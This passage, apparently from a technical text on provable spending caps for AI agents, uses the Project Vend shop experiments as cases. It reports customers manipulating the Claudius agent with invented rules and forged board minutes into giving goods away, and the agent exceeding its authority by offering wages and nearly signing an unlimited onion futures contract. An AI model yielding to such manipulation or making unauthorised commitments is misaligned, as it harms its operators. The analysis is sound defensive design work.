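If an agent has no income and every call uses at least one unit, its budget cap also limits how deeply calls can nest. With a cap of 1,000, at most 1,000 callers can wait at once. But if each caller can resume at any of five points, the number of positions would have about 700 digits, so the operator must still set a much lower depth limit. Splitting the budget at each call avoids the stack, provided the caller reserves enough to finish after the answer arrives.

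### What customers got from Claudius

Promises are the hardest of the three cases, and customers can easily obtain them, as happened in a real shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small office shop for about a month. They told Claudius that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. This is the lower limit of an energy game, but here it existed only as an instruction in the prompt.

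The customers, Anthropic's own employees, persuaded Claudius to issue many discount codes and lower prices it had already quoted. Some got goods for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Claudius also bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claudius said it would end the codes, but it offered them again within days. Another employee got $200 by saying that Claudius had already committed to a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

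In The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Claudius started with $1,000, and in the first version a person had to approve each purchase. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to announce two hours of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule, and Claudius set every price to zero. It gave away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and by then was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

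Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the project's second phase, which had newer models, better tools and another agent that acted as chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. People still checked every purchase in Anthropic's shops, but customers could also get money out of the shops through refunds and credits.

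The Wall Street Journal also tested this version, which was allowed to place orders of up to $80 on its own. The reporter who had won the free goods presented forged minutes of a board meeting. The chief executive eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

Models have since become much better at running a business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average bank balance of $15,515. A high balance doesn't show that a model would also resist a determined group of reporters.

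### Promises as debts

Few of Claudius's losses would have exceeded a spending cap. In the shop example, the thresholds don't depend on the user's payment, so they remain valid even if the agent lowers every price to zero. The shop would then lose stock it has already paid for, which the balance doesn't measure. To limit that loss, an operator needs a second budget for the value of goods given away. A shield can check each refund as an ordinary charge.

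No money leaves the account when an agent grants store credit, promises wages or guarantees a price. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, though it had no authority to hire. In one of Andon Labs' later cafés, the lead agent interviewed baristas and made job offers without a human making the decision.

An employee also asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The two agents were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. At $1 a pound the shop would have owed $140, and at $2 it would have owed $540. The contract set no maximum payment, so no finite balance is sure to cover it and its threshold is infinite. The chief executive cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that US law bans such contracts for onions.

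If a promise does have a maximum, the shield can treat it as a debt from the moment the agent makes it. Let L be the most that all outstanding promises together could cost. At each position *u*, the shield keeps

balance ≥ f(*u*) + L.

A promise works like a reservation that is settled over a longer period. A promise that could use up to *m* units raises L by *m*, so the shield allows it only if the balance covers the increase. If the customer later claims *a* units, where *a* ≤ *m*, the balance falls by *a* and L falls by *m*, so the inequality still holds. If the promise expires, L falls and the balance stays the same.

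The double refund raises L by 8, so an order with this promise has a threshold of 3 + 8 = 11. Solving the graph with the promise included gave 10, because a user who claims the double refund doesn't also need a handover. Simply adding 8 reserves one unit too many, but the operator doesn't have to foresee the promise.

Subscriptions without an end date are harder to budget for. CBS News describes a simulation in which the agent closed its business after ten days without sales, then noticed that it was still being charged a $2 fee. In the shop graph, such a fee would change the weight of the free loop at S to −2, so stopping would no longer protect the balance. The only other plan is to keep opening orders, which loses 6 units per lap if the user disputes each one and gets a refund. Value iteration then returns infinity at all four positions. The shield can avoid this by allowing only fixed-term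 subscriptions and reserving their full price. If the agent can always cancel, the shield can instead reserve the price of cancelling.

A trusted list of promises also protects against invented ones. The employee who got the $200 discount would have had to point to an entry in the list.

The weak point is recognising a promise. Claudius made its promises in chat messages, and no program can reliably find every binding sentence in free text. A second model isn't a reliable check either, as the chief executive's decisions show. It seems safer to let the agent commit the shop only through a tool call that specifies an amount and an expiry date, and to tell customers that nothing else is binding. The game graph can't be used to determine whether a court would agree.

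### Which remedies keep the proof

| Remedy | When the cap remains provable | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the permitted actions | No permitted action has effects outside the graph | A general tool hides many actions behind one name |
| Meter every paid channel | The ledger reserves the highest price before each payment | The loss through a missed channel has no limit |
| Charge obligations when the agent makes them | Each has a maximum and passes through the ledger | A promise in free text escapes the charge |
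| Recompute thresholds when the graph changes | The balance covers the new credit at the current position | A late change can only limit further losses |
| Outer cap at a provider or bank | Only for payments from that account | Debts and other accounts lie outside it |

The fixed task graph in *Bounded Autonomy* is an example of the first remedy. Freezing a list of tool names isn't enough, though, if one of the tools runs programs. The operator also has to run those programs in a sandbox, a closed environment without passwords or network access. This makes the agent less useful, because it can no longer build a tool that connects to a new service.

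With metering, the proof holds only if the ledger reserves the price before each payment, as it does for model calls. Metering a payment after it is made only limits the loss.

If the graph changes during a run, the operator can recompute the thresholds, but the new ones may come too late, as when the human desk closes while an order is open. The cap can still be proved only if the balance is at least f′(*u*), the new credit for the current position *u*. For example, if the shop introduces the double refund for all orders, an agent at D with a balance of 5 is safe because the shield blocks further orders, but an agent at O with a balance of 1 is not safe.

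New moves for player 2 can only raise the minimum initial credits, so value iteration can continue from the old values instead of restarting from zero. The templates of Anand and colleagues support this kind of incremental update. The operator still has to notice that the graph has changed.

A cap enforced by the bank doesn't need a graph. If the agent pays from a prepaid account that the bank never lets go below zero, total payments from that account can't exceed the deposit, whatever programs, sub-agents or promises the agent creates. This is also a proof, but it is narrower because it covers only those payments. The bank may decline the payment for a handover and leave a complaint unresolved, and a customer with a valid claim to a double refund can still sue. A limit on each transaction, such as the one on Claudius's orders, is even weaker because it doesn't limit the number of transactions.

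Another approach is to change strategy when an assumption about the environment fails. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) describe a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, on the assumption that every door keeps opening. Before the run, their method computes one strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening, so ten doors require 1,024 strategies. During the run, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot chooses among the strategies at random, favouring those that fit the estimates. On all the benchmarks, the method settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps.

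The proof of convergence requires a non-hostile environment, in which the robot's actions don't affect which doors keep opening and the time between openings has an upper bound. A customer who pays for small orders until the agent trusts him, then disputes a large one, breaks the first condition. Even in such an environment, the method guarantees the right strategy only in the long run, and a single overdraft before then breaks a cap.

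An agent can adapt safely, however, if it does so only within the thresholds, because the shield's guarantee holds for any choice among the allowed actions. In the shop, a monitor could learn that the refund system often fails and steer complaints to the human desk. If the monitor is wrong, some customers wait longer than necessary, but the balance stays at or above zero.
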